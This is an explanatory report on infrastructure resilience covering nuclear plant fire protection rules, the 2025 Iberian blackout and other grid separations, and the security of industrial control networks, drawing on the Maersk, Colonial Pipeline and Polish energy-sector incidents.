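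Browns Ferry 1 was one of the plants that used them. TVA had shut it down in 1985 and restarted it in 2007 after spending $1.8 billion on the work. NIRS objected that the NRC had chosen not to enforce the rule, letting the reactor restart without the required separation. The group argued that smoke, flames or radiation could delay or stop a worker on the way to a valve, whereas an intact fire barrier protects the cables without anyone having to act.

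In 1975 the operators saved the plant by improvising, largely from the control room, with circuits that the fire had spared. Owners could cite this in defence of manual actions, but those actions are for cases in which such circuits have failed. A rehearsed action on a short, smoke-free route may still be dependable, but no regulator had checked which of the unapproved actions were.

### Calculating the risk under NFPA 805

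In 2004 the NRC gave owners an alternative to Appendix R, based on the National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 805. Owners can justify a layout by modelling fires and calculating the risk, instead of meeting a fixed distance or barrier rating. The change resembles SOLAS's move from fixed limits on bulkhead spacing to an index of survival. An owner must apply to amend the plant's licence, but Lochbaum explains that manual actions meeting the standard's criteria then no longer need individual approval. Lochbaum believes the NRC adopted the option to avoid a large number of requests to approve existing manual actions.

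A simple version of the calculation multiplies the chances of each step towards an accident:

risk of core damage = frequency of fires × chance that a fire disables both trains × chance that other cooling fails

Suppose that a serious fire starts in a room once in 1,000 years, that one in 20 such fires reaches both sets of cables before anyone puts it out, and that workers then fail to restore cooling by hand one time in 50. The risk is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a million per year. An owner might reasonably conclude that moving the cables would improve safety very little. But if smoke in the corridor makes the workers fail one time in five, the risk is ten times as high. Critics who object to manual actions are therefore partly disputing how often workers would fail, which is hard to measure without a real fire.

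Some of the data on materials is also weak. Taylor and McGrattan describe tests of fire-retardant cable coatings. The NRC began the tests because its guidance for such calculations was unclear and lacked measurements. Inspectors have noticed old coatings changing in appearance, but little or no information exists on how age affects their performance. The researchers expect to finish testing aged coatings by the end of fiscal year 2027 and are withholding their conclusions until then.

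Under NFPA 805, an owner cannot rely on the calculation alone. For approaches outside the standard's usual methods, the NRC must also find that the plant keeps its safety margins and its defence in depth, from fire prevention to safe shutdown. At Shearon Harris and Oconee, the first two plants to try the option, the work was far more complex and took far more staff time than people had expected.

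According to Lochbaum, about a third of operating US reactors complied with neither Appendix R nor NFPA 805 in December 2015. They included all three reactors at Browns Ferry, 40 years after the fire. The NRC had approved TVA's plan to move them to NFPA 805 that October and had given TVA until the end of each reactor's second refuelling shutdown to finish.

### The rules in 2026

Owners could still use either route in the summer of 2026. The eCFR's *§ 50.48 Fire protection* was in force in July, and CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Appendix R to Part 50*, contained the same three protections when checked on 26 August. Plants licensed since 1979 follow the fire conditions in their own licences unless they have adopted NFPA 805.

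In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules, following a presidential order to overhaul them. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the revision would let owners propose risk-based alternatives to many fixed criteria without seeking an exemption. Fire protection is not among the 17 main provisions that Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes. The effect on cable separation at existing plants may be small, since their owners already have a risk-based alternative. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. In late October the agency completed its first major reactor rule under the order, a separate measure on the use of test data from government reactor projects, according to gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing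 for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026).

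## The Iberian blackout of 2025 and the splitting of power grids

A power grid joins regions so that power stations in one can supply customers in another. Failures can spread along the same lines, so automatic relays disconnect the lines in an emergency. On 28 April 2025, relays separated Spain and Portugal from France three seconds before the Iberian grid collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, but the rest of Europe was barely affected. When the European grid split in two in January 2021, both halves kept running. A month later, Texas had to cut off millions of customers during a winter storm, and its links to other grids could bring in very little power.

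### Synchronous grids and the links between them

The current in Europe's alternating-current (AC) grids completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). Large rotating generators connected by AC lines all turn in step, which engineers call synchronism. If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid, and the reverse happens if generation exceeds demand.

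Power flows from a region whose generators are slightly ahead in the cycle to one whose generators are slightly behind. For two regions joined by AC lines, the flow is roughly

P = (V₁ × V₂ ÷ X) × sin δ

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X measures how strongly the lines oppose alternating current, and δ is the angle between the two groups of generators. Suppose the lines can carry at most 6,000 megawatts (MW). They carry 3,000 MW at an angle of 30 degrees, about 5,200 MW at 60 degrees and 6,000 MW at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, a wider angle reduces the flow. The region ahead can then no longer export its surplus, so its generators speed up while those in the region behind slow down, and the two regions lose synchronism. Losing one of the lines increases X, which lowers the maximum that the remaining lines can carry.

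Currents and voltages on the lines then swing violently enough to damage equipment. Relays detect the swings and open the circuit breakers, like watertight doors that close by themselves.

A direct-current (DC) link has a converter station at each end, one turning AC into DC and the other turning it back, so the two grids do not have to be in step. Operators choose how much power the link carries, and it does not respond to a falling frequency unless its controls include that function.

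Inside a region, the main automatic defence is load shedding, in which relays disconnect blocks of demand as the frequency falls. In Spain, the relays first disconnect the pumps that refill hydroelectric reservoirs, at 49.5 Hz. Factories and ordinary customers follow from 49 Hz, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the grid operator Red Eléctrica.

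### Too little room for rising voltage

Load shedding responds to frequency, but the Iberian grid failed because of high voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when less power is flowing.

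In the half hour before the blackout, power and frequency swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. The Spanish and French operators calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and connecting more lines, but both measures raised the voltage. The voltage had dipped during the swings, so the Spanish operator had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and that staff had to switch by hand. At 12:32 p.m. only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, according to the official findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

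Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that halved its output therefore halved its absorption, even if the voltage was rising. Several large conventional generators were supposed to respond to the voltage but often absorbed less than they should have.

Spain's grid also had little margin for high voltage. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spain's power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. High voltage could therefore act as a common cause, disconnecting many plants that had no fault themselves.

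### From the first trip to the blackout

The expert panel reconstructed the last minute and a half as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise as wind and solar output falls |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
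| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last AC lines to France and Morocco are open |
| 12:33:24 | The DC link to France stops, and the Iberian grid collapses |

The Granada transformer had been absorbing reactive power as well as delivering electricity. When it tripped, the voltage at the nearby transmission substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. The lost generation also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further. Each later trip had the same two effects and made the next one more likely.

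The three losses came to 2,010 MW. Wind and solar plants had already shed about 525 MW in the minute before, bringing the total to roughly a tenth of Spanish demand, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW. Spain had been exporting up to 1,500 MW at 12:32:00, but 80 seconds later it was importing about 4,600 MW over the AC lines from France as power flowed in to fill the gap. The grids on either side of the border then fell out of step, and the relays cut those lines with the Iberian frequency at about 48.5 Hz.

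The DC link made the shortage worse because operators had set it to send a constant 1,000 MW to France, and it kept doing so after the AC lines had opened. Red Eléctrica says the link could not respond to changes in frequency because the French grid operator had declined that function when the link was designed.

Red Eléctrica also blames power plants for disconnecting while the transmission voltage was still within limits. It has an interest in that explanation, because it was partly responsible for controlling the voltage. The panel agreed that many plants had unsuitable protection settings, but it also criticised the slow manual reactors and the narrow margin in the Spanish rules. Its simulations showed that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

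### Why load shedding could not stop it

Load shedding began as designed. The first two steps disconnected about 2,600 MW of pumps, and later steps disconnected factories and other customers. This reduced the shortage of power, but it also left the lines more lightly loaded and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. In some neighbourhoods, load shedding may also have cut off rooftop solar panels that were helping to meet demand.

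More rotating machinery would have slowed the fall in frequency, but in the panel's simulations the peninsula still lost synchronism because generators were disconnecting too fast. Some early commentary had blamed the blackout on a lack of such machinery. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors and defence plans that react to rapid changes in voltage.

In July 2021 the peninsula's grid was cut off from the rest of Europe for about an hour after communication failed between the emergency services and a grid operator. Some customers lost power, but the defence plans worked, according to ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency, in its summary *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022). In 2025, by contrast, the grid was already collapsing when the lines to the rest of Europe disconnected.

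The separation protected France, where only a small area near the border briefly lost power. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1,310 MW French nuclear reactor also disconnected several minutes later. The rest of Europe had enough generation to absorb such losses.

Portugal also lost power, although none of its generators had disconnected before 12:33:18, because the grid split along the French border, leaving it connected to Spain. Red Eléctrica argues that no protection system could have confined the failure to one part of the peninsula, because the grid there is a dense mesh. Operators could not know in advance which substations the high voltage would affect, or whether the rest of the grid would have a workable balance of generation and demand.

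### Restarting with power from outside

Most power stations need electricity to start their pumps and controls. After a total blackout, operators can draw it from a neighbouring grid or use the few stations that can start alone, a process called a black start.

Spain could draw power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running. Hernani, near the French border, was the first substation on the peninsula to regain power, about ten minutes after the collapse, according to Red Eléctrica. The link with Morocco was working again at 13:04. France eventually supplied up to 2,000 MW and Morocco 900 MW, Linnert and colleagues report.

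Spain, Portugal's only neighbour on land, was also blacked out. After failed attempts, Portugal's two black-start stations began working at 16:11 and 17:26, and the first line from Spain came back at 18:36, according to the chronology ENTSO-E (2025) published soon after the blackout. Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00. Spain had started earlier but had more than four times as much demand to restore.

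Small islands of restored power are fragile. Connecting 30 MW of demand adds 10% to the load of a 300 MW island, but only 0.1% to that of a 30,000 MW grid. According to INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, operators began by reconnecting about 5 MW at a time, and reconnecting too quickly caused new collapses. Several islands in Spain also failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore these areas from neighbouring ones.

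### The split of 8 January 2021

The European split began at a substation in Ernestinovo, Croatia. The main conductors there formed two groups, joined by a switch called a busbar coupler. That afternoon, unusually large flows from the Balkans towards colder western Europe overloaded the coupler. Alarms sounded, but the Croatian operators' forecasts suggested the situation was stable. Their model for the automatic security calculations represented the two groups of conductors as one, without the coupler.

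At 14:04:25 the coupler tripped. The current moved to other equipment, which also tripped, and within about 20 seconds relays had opened every remaining line between the Romanian-Ukrainian border and the Adriatic. The lines had been carrying about 5,800 MW from south-east to north-west. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) describes what happened on each side of the split.

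| | North-west | South-east |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate imbalance | 5,800 MW too little | 5,800 MW too much |
| Change in frequency | 0.06 Hz a second | 0.3 Hz a second |
| Most extreme frequency | 49.74 Hz | 50.6 Hz |
| Responses | Reserves; 1,700 MW of industrial demand cut in France and Italy; up to 595 MW over DC links | Generators reduced output; 975 MW of generation cut in Turkey |

The frequency changed five times as fast in the south-east because that area had much less rotating machinery to resist the change. But both areas were large compared with the imbalance, and neither had a runaway rise in voltage. The factories that lost power had contracts allowing it. Operators reconnected the two areas at 15:08.

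About 5,200 MW of generation disconnected during the separation, although the frequency stayed within the 49 to 51 Hz range that new plants must withstand. Some of the plants were following older national rules, but others were breaking the rules that applied to them. In Spain four years later, plants that disconnected too readily again made an emergency worse.

### Texas in February 2021

Most of Texas has its own AC grid. In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and interrupted their supply of natural gas. For two days an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was out of service, equal to nearly half of the grid's record winter demand. At the worst point, the operator ordered demand cut by 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, according to the US energy regulator FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021).

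Cutting demand was the right remedy here because generation was short. The frequency still stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. S&P Global (2021) reports that if it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected, possibly bringing down the whole grid.

The cuts also reduced the fuel supply. Most of the gas facilities investigators surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect, so some lost the electricity they needed to supply power stations. Power cuts of all kinds, including those from storm damage, caused about a fifth of the fall in gas production, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

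DC links could bring at most 1,220 MW into Texas, about 6% of the demand that the state had to cut. Two neighbouring grid operators, MISO and SPP, belong to the much larger eastern grid and imported nearly 13,000 MW from farther east. They also cut off customers because of the shortage, but MISO cut only up to 700 MW and SPP up to about 2,700 MW, and the cuts lasted hours instead of days.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the weak links, because the cold did far more damage to power plants in Texas. Stronger links would not simply have added to the total supply either, because extra imports to Texas would have left less for MISO and SPP, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Some lines in MISO were already so full that it had to cut off more customers to avoid overloading them. Separation from the eastern grid did not protect Texas from the weather,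 which caused the shortages on both sides.

### How much reserve four areas need

Connected areas can share the spare capacity they keep for unexpected changes in demand or generation. Suppose that four areas each have fluctuations with a standard deviation of 500 MW, and that each holds three standard deviations, or 1,500 MW, in reserve. Separately they need 6,000 MW. If the fluctuations are independent, a shortage in one area often coincides with a surplus in another, and the standard deviation of the total is

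√(500² + 500² + 500² + 500²) = 1,000 MW.

Three standard deviations of the total are 3,000 MW, so the areas need only half as much reserve if they pool it.

Pooling saves less if the same weather affects all the areas. If the fluctuations in any two areas have correlation ρ, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always moving together), the pooled reserve is 3,000 × √(1 + 3ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Pooled reserve | Saving |
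|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 MW | 50% |
| 0.2 | 3,795 MW | 37% |
| 0.5 | 4,743 MW | 21% |
| 0.8 | 5,532 MW | 8% |
| 1 | 6,000 MW | None |

Weather can affect very large areas at once. On 6 June 2023, wind farms with a combined capacity of 60,000 MW across Texas, SPP and MISO produced only 300 MW, according to NERC, the North American grid reliability body.

Pooling reserves also makes a later separation more dangerous. If the four areas divide the 3,000 MW equally, each has 750 MW, or 1.5 standard deviations. With normally distributed fluctuations, an area cut off from the others would be short of power 6.7% of the time, compared with 0.13% if it had kept its own 1,500 MW. If the areas stayed connected and kept all 6,000 MW, the chance of a shortage would fall to about one in a billion, assuming their fluctuations were independent, but they would not reduce their total reserves.

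### The case for more interconnection

Neighbouring regions often have different mixes of power plants and reach peak demand at different times, so one may have spare power when another needs it. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), an advocacy group for transmission lines, argues that sharing power lowers costs and improves reliability, especially in emergencies. Linnert and colleagues recommend more AC and DC links in Europe. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica also calls for a stronger connection with France, citing the existing link's role in the recovery.

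A NERC study recommended adding 35,000 MW of transfer capability between US regions, Utility Dive reports. *ITCS Summary for SAWG* (2024), a presentation by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, puts the state's share at 14,100 MW and its possible shortage in extreme weather at 18,926 MW. Links to regions outside the extreme weather would help most, since nearby regions may have no power to spare.

The Texas operator replied that more generation would be "a better approach", according to Utility Dive. NRG (2025), a company that owns power plants, argued that new links would drive local plants out of business and leave Texas relying on imports that might not be available in a crisis. NRG would lose money if cheaper imports arrived, but its argument resembles the reserve calculation, in which areas that rely on one another become weaker when separated. Requiring each area to keep a minimum reserve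 of its own would reduce this danger but give up some of the savings.

Large AC grids also have problems that small ones avoid, such as distant regions swinging against one another. Two oscillations preceded the Iberian blackout. The first came from within Spain. The second was a swing between regions of the European grid, and Enlit reports that the expert panel found it poorly damped. The connection with Europe therefore contributed indirectly to the high voltage.

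### The case for planned islanding

Planned islanding means splitting a grid along chosen boundaries in an emergency so that the parts keep running separately. In January 2021 the grid split wherever the relays happened to open. Engineers could instead choose the boundaries in advance and give each island enough generation, voltage control and equipment for a black start. If one island failed, its neighbours would still have power to help restart it.

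The flow across a boundary just before a cut becomes the imbalance afterwards, so the best place to cut is across lines that are carrying little power, and those lines change from hour to hour. Portugal's border with Spain is a plausible place to cut, because Portugal has its own operator and links to no other country. But on the morning of the blackout, Portugal had scheduled imports of 2,000 MW from Spain, about a third of the 5,900 MW of demand that it later lost. An early cut would have forced it to shed roughly that much demand at once, or find replacement power within seconds. Losing a third of its demand for an hour would still have been better than losing all of it for most of a day.

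Deciding in time whether to split a grid is difficult. The grid lost synchronism about 22 seconds after the Granada trip and about three seconds after the losses near Badajoz, so only an automatic system could have acted. Such a system would cause blackouts if it split a grid that would have recovered. Network models of cascades can help engineers choose boundaries, but engineers also need to know how plants will behave in practice, and in 2025 many did not operate as the rules required. The failed islands during the restoration show that keeping a small grid stable is hard even when operators have hours to do it. The panel recommended realistic tests of black starts and island operation every three years.

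DC links could provide some of the benefits of both approaches, since they can carry power between grids that are not synchronised. In January 2021 they automatically delivered extra power from the Nordic countries and Great Britain. The link between Spain and France could have stopped exporting as the Iberian frequency fell, but its controls did not allow this. Red Eléctrica has recommended adding frequency control to existing and future links. Frequency control would have reduced the shortage by at least 1,000 MW, but it would not have stopped plants from disconnecting because of high voltage.

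## Industrial control networks: Maersk, Colonial Pipeline and the zone model

Companies used to keep their industrial control networks separate from their office networks, but later connected them to save labour and share data. In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya wiped computers throughout the shipping company Maersk and halted 17 of its port terminals. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States after finding an intrusion in its office network, although investigators found no evidence that the intruders had reached the pipeline's controls. In December 2025 attackers entered a Polish heating plant's network by way of a wind farm and stopped a turbine at the plant.

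### Why companies joined the networks

Most industrial equipment is run by programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. Early controllers communicated over short cables in their manufacturers' own formats, and changing a setting usually meant going to the machine. Designers therefore saw little need for controllers to check who had sent a command. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that engineers designed many control systems for safety and reliability, not cyber security.

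Each connection to the outside had a good reason. A turbine manufacturer can diagnose a fault from another country instead of sending an engineer. Planners can see how full the tanks are, and the billing department can collect meter readings without a visit. Some sites could hardly operate without remote access. The substations that connect Polish wind farms to the grid, for example, typically have no staff.

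Control rooms also began to use the same operating systems and network equipment as offices, because these were cheaper than specialised products. This removed some accidental diversity, so a program written to attack office computers could now also run on an operator's computer.

### The Purdue model and IEC 62443

In the early 1990s a group led by Theodore Williams at Purdue University described a factory's computers as a stack of levels. The group wanted to organise the flow of information, but security engineers later used the levels to decide where to put boundaries.

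| Level | Function | Example in a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Billing, email, purchasing |
| 3.5 (a later addition) | Buffer between office and plant | Copy of the plant's readings |
| 3 | Management of the whole site | Store of past readings, maintenance schedule |
| 2 | Supervision | Operators' screens and alarms |
| 1 | Control | Controllers for pumps and chlorine |
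| 0 | Physical process | Pumps, valves and sensors |

The strict version provides defence in depth by letting each level communicate only with its neighbours. An intruder in the billing office must get through the buffer, the site systems and the supervisory computers before sending a command to a pump. The levels do not separate the machines within them, so an intruder who reaches one controller at level 1 may be able to reach all of them. A device with its own mobile connection can also bypass all the levels, as happened in Poland.

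Under IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the security of industrial systems, engineers group equipment with similar security needs into *zones* and define the *conduits* through which the zones may communicate. In this report's terms, a zone is a compartment and a conduit is a guarded opening. The engineers assess the risk to each zone and choose a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with large resources). Two pumping stations at the same Purdue level can be separate zones, and a dangerous process can have stronger protection than the one next to it.

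### A small waterworks

A hypothetical waterworks filters river water, adds chlorine and pumps the water to a town. Its engineers divide it into five zones: treatment, pumping, supervision, a buffer network and the office. They block all traffic between zones except the following.

| From | To | Permitted traffic | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and pumping | Supervision | Readings and alarms | No commands |
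| Supervision | Treatment and pumping | New settings | Controllers reject values outside fixed limits |
| Pumping | Treatment | Rate of flow, used to set the chlorine dose | This one reading only |
| Supervision | Buffer | Copy of readings | One-way link |
| Office | Buffer | Requests for readings, and the replies | Named users only |
| Contractor | Treatment or pumping, through a gateway in the buffer | Repairs | Off unless an operator turns it on |

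Suppose someone in the office opens an infected attachment. The intruder can reach the buffer and falsify the readings the billing department uses, but has no route to the pumps. An intruder who takes over the supervisory computers can do more harm. The limits in the controllers are then the last protection, and they work only if the intruder cannot change them over the same connection. To prevent this, the engineers could require someone to turn a key on the controller before it accepts new limits.

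*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from six other countries, recommends that the plant send a copy of its stored readings outward. Office systems can then query the copy without contacting the plant.

A one-way link, or data diode, physically limits data to one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant's end and only a light detector at the other, so nobody can reverse the flow by changing a setting. By contrast, an administrator can mistakenly open a firewall, the filter between two networks.

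The drawback is that the receiver cannot report missing messages. If the plant sends a reading every ten seconds and the link loses one message in 1,000, about 3,150 readings a year disappear. Sending each reading three times would reduce this to about one every 300 years if the losses were independent. A fault lasting several seconds could destroy all three copies, so the sender has to space them out.

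Repairs need traffic in both directions, so the contractor has a separate conduit. The plant opens the connection outward to the gateway, where the contractor joins it, so the plant never accepts a connection from outside. If operators turn the connection on for 24 hours a year, it is open 0.3% of the time. An intruder who already controls the gateway can wait for it to open, so the gateway needs frequent updates and strong login checks. NCSC advises against adding a second diode pointing inward and using ordinary software to carry requests and replies across the pair, because harmful data can then travel in again.

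The zone plan does not show how long the waterworks can run without the office. If the office orders the chlorine and the tank holds two weeks' supply, the waterworks can manage without the office for two weeks. But if the operators' computers check passwords on a server in the office, the next shift may be unable to log in. To prevent this, the engineers would have to put a password server inside the waterworks, which would be another machine to maintain.

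### Air gaps, memory sticks and laptops

An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. It blocks an intruder who depends on a live connection, but files still have to cross it. Technicians carry in software updates on memory sticks and connect laptops they have used elsewhere. Stuxnet, the program that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, probably entered the plant on removable media. Its designers had built the sabotage into the program, so it could run without a live connection.

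NCSC gives the simpler example of an infected laptop plugged into a production network. A technician who visits ten isolated plants with the same laptop can infect all ten, even though no cable joins them. The plants can reduce this risk by keeping a laptop at each site and scanning every file on a separate machine before it enters the network, although scanning may miss new malware.

Some networks that are described as air-gapped still have outside connections. The NCSC warns that network diagrams may omit a radio link that is still part of the network's edge. A real air gap slows the installation of security updates and prevents specialists outside the plant from watching for intruders. A waterworks that uses a one-way link instead can send its security records to those specialists without letting anything back in.

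### NotPetya at Maersk

NotPetya first spread through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that Maersk had the program on a computer in its Odesa office. From there NotPetya could spread automatically, using flaws in Windows and passwords it collected from infected machines. It could infect even a fully updated computer if an administrator's password from another machine worked on it.

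Maersk's network had few internal boundaries to stop this. According to Greenberg, some of its IT managers had proposed a redesign in 2016, citing insufficient segmentation among other weaknesses. The company approved and funded the project, but senior managers' bonuses did not depend on it, and they never carried it out.

The program did not infect the ships' computers. But the terminals had lost the software that received each ship's list of containers, so staff did not know what was on board or where it should go. At 17 of Maersk's 76 terminals, gates stayed shut, cranes stood idle and lorries queued outside. The ships and cranes depended on information from compartments that had failed, even where their own machinery still worked.

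To rebuild the network, Maersk needed a copy of the directory that recorded its users and their access rights. It kept this directory on about 150 servers called domain controllers, which continually copied changes to one another, so if one broke, the others had the same information. This protected well against separate breakdowns, but NotPetya wiped the servers at the same time. Staff found recent backups of most other servers but none of the directory.

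One domain controller, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the controller's data to the recovery team in England, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to London. Maersk's design had not included a separate copy like this, although a backup on a disconnected disk would have done the same job at very little cost.

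Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The company estimated its loss at $250 million to $300 million. The reusable passwords and connected directory servers were nearly a common cause of failure like the one in the example of ten network segments.

### Why Colonial Pipeline stopped

Colonial's pipeline system runs more than 5,500 miles between the Gulf Coast and New York Harbor. In 2021 it carried about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, nearly half of what the East Coast used. Joseph Blount, then Colonial's chief executive, gave Congress the company's account of the shutdown in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021).

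| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 7 May, just before 5:00 a.m. | An employee finds a ransom note on an office system |
| About 5:55 a.m. | Staff begin to shut down the pipeline |
| 6:10 a.m. | The whole pipeline has stopped |
| Within hours | Some local lines restart under manual operation |
| Saturday 8 May | The company pays a ransom of about $4.4 million |
| Wednesday 12 May, evening | The company begins to return all lines to service |

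The intruders had used an old remote-access account that was not supposed to be active and needed only a password. They belonged to a criminal group called DarkSide, which encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. A month later, investigators still had no evidence that the group had entered the control network.

Colonial said it stopped the pipeline to keep the malware from reaching the control network, if it had not already. Staff did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread. They also considered whether someone had physically attacked the pipeline, and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect it. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that even a "one percent chance" of a compromised control network justified the shutdown (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

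That reasoning depends on how much worse a breach of the controls would have been. If p is the chance of a breach, H is the harm that stopping would prevent and S is the harm of the shutdown, then stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > S.

If p is 1%, H must be more than 100 times S. This is conceivable, since somebody who controlled the pumps and valves might have caused a rupture or an explosion. But S was also large. At the normal rate, the pipeline would have carried about 550 million gallons in those five and a half days, and manual operation replaced only a small part of that. A senator at the hearing said nearly 16,000 filling stations had run out of fuel, partly because of panic buying.

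Staff could not have calculated this at 5:55 a.m. According to Blount, it probably took days to learn whether the intruders had reached the controls. A boundary between the two networks may have held, but the operators could not rely on it because they had no quick way to check. Better evidence about the boundary would have lowered p and might have allowed them to keep pumping.

KEYT's *Colonial Pipeline not likely to pay millions in ransom demanded by hackers*, a local station's copy of a CNN report, gives a different reason. Three people briefed on the matter told CNN that the company had stopped the pipeline because its billing system was compromised and it feared it could not work out what customers owed. One person familiar with the response called the billing system central to the pipeline's operation.

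Billing is a plausible reason for the shutdown, because Colonial does not own the fuel. It carries fuel for many customers from 29 refineries to about 260 delivery points, and has to know who receives what. But the control room supervisor ordered the shutdown soon after the discovery of the attack, under a rule that let any employee stop work for safety. Billing therefore better explains why the shutdown lasted as long as it did than why it began.

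Blount's testimony supports part of this explanation. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that during the first week the company concentrated on restoring the office systems it needed to restart the pipeline safely. Colonial restarted without all of its office systems, since it was still restoring seven finance systems in the week of the hearing, almost four weeks later. It could therefore have kept working copies of the few essential systems on the control side of the boundary. The waterworks would do the same with its password server.

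Colonial's other option was to operate the entire pipeline by hand, but the operations team judged that repairing the critical office systems would be quicker. Manual operation also depended on older employees who remembered how to do it, and Blount said many people with that experience had retired.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers damaged control equipment at many Polish energy sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer incident response team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. In August 2026 the team disclosed an attack on a second heating plant. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the campaign as the first purely destructive cyberattack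 on the country's energy sector.

The team attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

The grid operators lost contact with the wind and solar farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating because their turbines and panels did not need outside instructions. CERT Polska judged that the attackers could have interrupted generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid at the time. The grid's size and the farms' ability to run without remote control therefore limited the harm even where the network boundaries failed.

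Many of the farms had divided their networks into segments, but at each farm a single device served as both the firewall between segments and the entry point for remote users. The device was exposed to the internet and required only a password to log in. Once the attackers had administrative control of it, they could give themselves access to every segment. Companies in the industry also often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to more than one farm.

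Many of the controllers and other devices behind the firewall still had the manufacturer's default password. At some farms, the operators' computers had a different password from the one the attackers knew. The attackers tried to guess it and failed, so those computers were not damaged.

At the large heating plant, the attackers obtained powerful administrative accounts and used the network's own management system to distribute a program that destroys files. The network's internal boundaries gave little protection against someone with those accounts, so the plant depended on security software on the individual machines, which detected and blocked the program.

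CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, to one of the wind farms. The plant's owner had probably not considered this route. The regional grid operator ran a private mobile network to communicate with power sites. At the wind farm, it required its own data to travel over a serial cable, a simple connection that makes it harder for an intruder at the farm to attack the operator. The cable met this requirement, but the mobile router at the end of it also had an administration port, which the installer had connected to the farm's ordinary network.

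From the router, the attackers could reach other customers of the private network, because the network's settings let any device contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heating plant, which had a default password and a connection to the plant's control network. The attackers also tried and failed to log in to the plant's main firewall from the inside, but they had already bypassed it.

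The attackers explored the plant's network for about a week, then stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators restored the controllers from backups, and customers kept their heat and electricity. Staff at first blamed contractors who were working on the site that day. The staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers remained active in the network until after 10. Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased records that investigators needed.

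The private mobile network connected two companies that had no reason to exchange commands. Neither company's zone plan would have shown the whole route. CERT Polska advises plants to treat a private network they cannot inspect as if it were the internet, and to allow only the specific connections they need. It also asks for settings that prevent devices on such a network from contacting one another. Its survey found that settings allowing such contact were common in Poland.

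### Planning to disconnect

Government advice had already covered some of these weaknesses. In May 2025 the US cyber agency CISA and three other federal bodies advised operators to remove control equipment from the public internet, change default passwords, separate control networks from office networks and practise manual control. Later that year NCSC and its partners published guidance on keeping a complete record of a control network, including its connections to other companies. Such a record would also help operators find accounts like the one at Colonial, which security tests had missed.

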